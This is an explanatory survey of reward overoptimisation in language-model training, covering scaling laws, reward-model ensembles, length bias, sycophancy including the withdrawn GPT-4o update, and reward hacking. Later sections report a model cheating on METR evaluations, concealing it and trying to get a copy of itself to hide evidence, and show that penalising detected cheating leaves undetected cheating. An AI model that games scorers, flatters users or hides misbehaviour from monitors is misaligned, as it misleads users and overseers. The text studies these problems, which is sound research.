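Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

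√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. A share p of the answers is relevant to any one prompt. The comparisons are chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than:

σ √(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The first uses the KL divergence. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Setting f to t times the answer's reward above the mean, for any positive t, gives:

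gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second bound depends on the number of comparisons in the data, M. These involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The best possible outcome is therefore the highest of about 2pM normally distributed rewards, and its expected value grows with the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

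Aouad and colleagues show that a method can come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which reveals the whole ranking and lets the policy choose the best relevant answer. The gain then depends on log(p√(2M)) instead of log(2pM), which lowers it by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. The result has the same form when the comparisons are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They tested every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent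 for √M and 57.1 percent for M.

These results clearly show diminishing returns, but they only weakly support √log M over log M. With the smallest proxy, the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √log M fitted better with the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The fit is encouraging because the theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, and these visibly were not. But Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences, and they approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting samples instead of training a policy.

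They conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many samples. With p = 0.01, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would raise the theoretical limit from 4.17σ to 4.69σ, a modest gain of 12 percent. Developers could use the rule to adjust an existing budget but not to set the initial one, because p is a stylised quantity that they would struggle to measure.

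The theory predicts that the true reward levels off rather than falls as optimisation continues. In the proof, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward. A real reward model can fall short of this ideal by giving confident scores to answers about which its data contain almost no evidence.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

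In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

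With weaker constraints, the models moved further from the reference model and eventually won less often. Many of these runs did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, takes the early decline in these runs as a sign that overoptimisation is intrinsic to preference-based training and not specific to RLHF.

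Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve but don't determine its exact form. GPT-4 is also a proxy for human readers, whose judgments could peak at different values of d.

IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation. Its loss is the squared difference between the margin and a fixed target, so widening the margin past the target raises the loss, whereas DPO's loss can keep falling as the margin widens.

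Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that leave many policies tied for the lowest loss. Suppose a reference model gives three answers equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, with each winning once. DPO's loss is then lowest for any policy that makes those two answers equally probable, whether it splits its probability between them or gives nearly all of it to the third answer, which no one has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. A DPO model's accuracy in ranking the pairs was also a poor predictor of the quality of its summaries, so developers can't rely on training statistics to find the point where quality peaks.

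### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment using open models and five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

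Suppose the proxies score one answer at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another at 1.5 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but only because of the 6, which is probably one proxy's mistake. The two conservative rules both choose the second answer. Using the lowest score gives 1 against 1.5, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0 against 1.5.

Neither conservative rule showed any overoptimisation with best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, and final gold reward was about 30 percent higher than with a single proxy. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges, the advantage rose to about 75 percent, and taking the mean no longer prevented a decline. These comparisons use the largest n, where the single proxies had passed their peak, so a developer who stopped at the best n would gain less from these rules.

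With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single proxy, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. For each model size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs therefore doesn't show how a reward model will behave when it is used to select answers.

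On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n produced these win rates against the supervised model, according to a larger reward model:

| Judge used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the ensemble members' pretraining helped more than varying their fine-tuning, which is a drawback for developers who can vary only the fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell as training continued, though this happened least often with the most varied ensembles. Overoptimisation looked worse when measured with a separate judge that had not been trained on the same preference data, which suggests that evaluators trained on that data share some of the proxies' mistakes.

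An ensemble of reward models can't correct an error that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several features that every member overrewarded, and language models trained with the ensemble exaggerated these features as much as those trained with a single reward model. Disagreement among the members is a useful sign of uncertainty in borderline cases, but far from the training data the members can all be wrong in the same way.

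Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so each reward model may add a different constant to its scores. The lowest score across several models is then meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to trust high scores less when the reference model rarely produces such answers. Huang and colleagues, whose theory of best-of-n with an imperfect reward model appeared earlier, derive their alternative from this principle. If ε is again the reward model's error on the reference model's answers and C is the policy's coverage figure, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

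average error under π ≤ √C · ε

For best-of-n with continuous rewards, C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raises the KL divergence only from 3.6 to 8.2 nats, but it raises C from 50 to 5,000 and the possible error tenfold. A large increase in possible error therefore adds little to a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues instead penalise the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. This produces the linear weighting described earlier, rather than the exponential weighting produced by a KL penalty.

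The difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties matters most when the proxy reward contains large errors. Suppose that before training, one answer in a thousand is nonsense with a proxy reward of 10, and the other answers' rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 2. We set each penalty so that training would raise the average proxy reward by 1.4 points if there were no nonsense. After training, nonsense makes up 39 percent of the answers under the KL penalty and 1 percent under the chi-squared penalty.

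On GSM8K mathematics problems with a weak reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method stayed level. The strength of the method's penalty still needs tuning, and making it stronger also penalizes rare answers that are good.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures unfamiliarity directly, using random network distillation. It trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on familiar examples, so a large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar answer. It then subtracts this error from the proxy reward before choosing among up to 512 samples. Plain best-of-n deteriorated badly, while penalty weights of about 0.6 to 0.8 preserved most of the benefit of extra samples. This method can flag an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate, if the answer looks unusual.

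### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can also gather new judgements on the answers that the tuned model now gives, then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a distance d into k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, the peak in the earlier example, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every round starts again on the steepest part of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Retraining also wouldn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

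New comparisons help only if the judges recognise what is wanted. In an early experiment with human feedback that Gao and colleagues cite, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour. Experiments with a gold reward model can't detect this kind of error, because they define the gold score as the truth.

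## Which unwanted habits does selection reward?

Selection amplifies any trait that raises the judge's score and varies between a model's answers, whether or not anyone wanted it. The tilted distribution makes this exact. Let f measure a trait, such as an answer's length, and let t = 1/β be the strength of selection. Differentiating the average of f under the tilted distribution gives:

d(average of f)/dt = Cov(f, r)

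Cov(f, r) is the covariance of the trait and the reward over the current distribution of answers. A trait spreads if it occurs more often in answers with high scores, even if it doesn't improve them. If every answer has the trait, or none does, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change how common the trait is.

Suppose a tenth of a model's answers open with a compliment, and the compliment adds 0.2 to the reward of an otherwise equally good answer. The reward model then predicts that people would prefer the complimentary answer 55 percent of the time. The target distribution multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.2/β), so the share of answers with one rises from 10 percent to 12 percent at β = 1, 45 percent at β = 0.1 and 86 percent at β = 0.05. The overconfident wording and the sameness described earlier can spread the same way.

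### Longer answers

Length is the habit researchers have measured most often. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Llama 7B with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD contains dialogues with artificially generated preferences. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards within each band before and after PPO. Any gain within a band must come from something other than length.

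They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The win rates below are against the supervised model, with OpenAI models as simulated human judges:

| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
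|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Training with a reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The simulated judges may prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues kept the longest of eight supervised answers, the win rate was 48 percent on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Length-only training also did worse on both datasets without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to fill the extra length with more description. Some of the added length may therefore have been useful.

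The bias toward longer answers came mostly from the reward models. The longer answer was preferred in only 56 to 63 percent of the training comparisons, depending on the dataset. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. If length and reward are normally distributed, the answer that the WebGPT reward model scores highest of eight will be about one standard deviation longer than average. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons. Their confident predictions usually favoured the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice.

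Changes to PPO reduced the growth in length but didn't stop it. On WebGPT, strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards and removing very long samples each cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128, still above the supervised model's 100. Balancing the preference data by length worked very well on Stack, where the resulting model wrote shorter answers than the supervised model and beat ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the same balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD a correlation of 0.62 with length remained.

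Length bias also persists in newer reward models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between length and reward after its correction, the lowest of the methods it compared. Some correlation may be appropriate, since a fuller answer is sometimes better.

### Controlling length without new problems

RLVR also lengthens answers, although verifiers don't reward length itself. This is partly because extra reasoning steps make a correct result more likely. Developers who want to limit length often subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. If every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, the shortest one then gets the highest reward, so training makes short wrong answers more likely.

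Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply the reward instead:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.80 at half the average length, 0.67 at the average and 0.50 at twice the average. A wrong answer earns zero at any length. After 800 training steps, the results were:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
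|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Multiplied reward | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The fixed limit barely lowered the score on MATH500 but lowered it a great deal on the harder AIME problems, so the model needed much of the length of its AIME answers to solve them. The multiplied reward cut more than half of the tokens on MATH500 and about a third on AIME without lowering either score.

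A penalty on one habit can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the answers, but the model also stated higher confidence and answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Its score on the multiple-choice MMLU test didn't change. Confidence and accuracy didn't change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the higher confidence and lower accuracy.

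Lamparth and colleagues explain that the reward model still favours traits that accompany length, so training shifts towards those traits. But the penalties were large, since eight points is far more than the score gap at which a reward model predicts a near-unanimous preference. Very short answers also leave little room for reasoning or qualifications, which could lower accuracy and raise stated confidence whatever traits the reward model favours.

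They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't establish whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the testers know the true reward. To find out, developers have to train a model with the corrected reward and measure several traits in its answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough evidence of this kind.

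### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of free-form task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and optimising answers against reward models sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues conclude that human preferences are likely part of the cause.

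In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage at which sycophancy begins. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including base, supervised, DPO and finished versions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In another, the user objected after the model answered.

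Counting changed answers can mislead, because tuned models start with much larger gaps between their first choice and the alternatives. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.20, so the right answer leads by log 3, or 1.10 nats. If a user's claim changes the probabilities to 0.35 and 0.45, it shifts the lead by 1.35 nats and changes the answer. A tuned model that starts at 0.95 and 0.01 has a lead of 4.55 nats, so an equal shift leaves its answer unchanged. Counting changed answers would make the tuned model look more independent, even though the claim influenced both models equally.

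By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved the base models more than an unreliable stranger's did. Post-training mostly preserved which claims had more influence. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between claims for each of five pairs of base and finished models on each of four datasets, and the same claim had the larger effect in both models in 196 of the 200 cases. Some training procedures made the differences between claims several times larger.

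When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers. The finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly and between 6 and 52 percent of those they had held most firmly. An objection that named another answer had a stronger effect, and most finished models then gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the main exception.

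Selection didn't create this habit in every model family. In Tülu 3, the SFT version backed down most often, and DPO reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage. Yao and colleagues also cite a study in which most of the growth came at the preference stage, and another in which small base models abandoned about half of their answers under a bare challenge. So both the example answers and the preference data can teach a model to back down, and how much each contributes varies between training procedures. Yao and colleagues tested only two turns and read the model's choice from a single token, so their experiments can't show how models behave when they reason first or face repeated pressure.

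### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and doubts, and urge them towards impulsive actions. In training the update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

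A modest change in how developers weigh two reward signals can reverse which answer selection favors. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below an honest one, while user ratings score it 0.5 above. If ratings make up 30 percent of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower overall. If they make up 50 percent, it scores 0.10 higher. At β = 0.1, the target distribution multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.55 in the first case and by 2.7 in the second.

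Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the favourable results. User ratings had helped train the model, so approval from users was weak evidence that the training had worked.

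OpenAI temporarily changed the model's standing instructions within days and began restoring the earlier version on April 28. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when other measurements were good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, also promised changes to the core training methods. Neither account gives figures for how much the behaviour changed or tests the user ratings separately from the rest of the update, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The ratings are therefore only a plausible cause.

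### Gaming the scorer

In verifiable tasks, reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A verifier can check only part of what developers want, so a program that exploits a flaw in the verifier's tests may earn the same reward as one that works.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem properly in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and gets a passing score by cheating in 10. Pass-or-fail training with a very small KL penalty has as its target the model's original distribution conditioned on success, and 91 percent of that distribution is cheating. On an easy problem, with 500 proper solutions and the same 10 successful cheats per 1,000 attempts, the share is only 2 percent. Selection therefore favours cheating most on hard problems, even if the model rarely tries it at first.

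METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt to improve the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

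| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the highest estimate is far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. The spread still shows how much a score can overstate ability when nobody checks whether the model cheated.

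METR tested a finished model, so the results can't establish which stage of training produced the cheating. METR also believes the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Comparing the same model before and after RLVR, with identical prompts, would give better evidence that selection was responsible.

Penalising detected cheating should reduce it, but the cheating that remains will be harder to detect. Suppose 5 percent of a model's attempts solve a problem properly, 4 percent cheat in a way that a monitor would detect and 1 percent cheat in a way that it wouldn't. Without the monitor, cheats make up 50 percent of the attempts counted as successful. If the monitor marks every cheat it detects as a failure, that share falls to 17 percent, all of it undetected.

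METR raises a similar concern about future models. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions there.

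### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat in training might also behave badly on unrelated tasks. The persona account gives a reason to expect this, since successful cheating could make a dishonest character more probable. Marks and colleagues' example of the model trained to write insecure code shows that narrow training can have such broad effects, but it doesn't show that rewarding a model for gaming a test has them.

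The same example suggests a remedy, since the broader change did not occur when the prompts openly asked for insecure code. Telling a model during training that exploiting the scorer is acceptable in that setting could similarly make its cheating weaker evidence about its character. The model would still learn to cheat, since the instruction doesn't change the reward, but the habit might spread less. Developers would have to test separately how much the model cheats and how far the habit spreads.

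METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and sometimes concealing what it had done. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. These behaviours could share a cause, or training could have rewarded each of them separately. METR focused on capabilities and didn't test whether one behaviour had led to another.

### Reasoning that the reward doesn't check

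RLVR usually scores only the final answer, so the written reasoning before it may be vague or have no effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests how much the answer depends on the reasoning. A program cuts the reasoning off after each token, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability of its original answer, pₖ. It compares this with the probability after all T tokens, p_T:

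CIR = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two probabilities of giving that answer. If the probability is 0.95 throughout, CIR is zero, because the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. If the probability stays at 0.10 for the first 80 percent of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is 0.34, using natural logarithms.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. After removing the stated answer, Yu and colleagues gave the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass even if it leaves out some necessary steps.

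They trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, each a different kind of puzzle or problem. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The model often didn't need the reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, training it to answer directly gave about the same accuracy. On tasks where either measure ended high, training with reasoning gave an average advantage of 18 points. The reward thus doesn't favour uninformative reasoning as it does length, but it gives the model no reason to avoid it either. Tasks with low CIR or SR before training also tended to have low values afterwards, so RLVR often preserved an existing weakness.

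A small amount of supervised fine-tuning before RLVR raised both CIR and SR. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both had ended near zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples before RLVR, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30 percent to 50 percent or more with the larger sets of examples.

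Adding CIR or SR to the reward also improved both measures, kept accuracy about the same, and required no examples from another model. A model rewarded for SR could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the measurement with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained.
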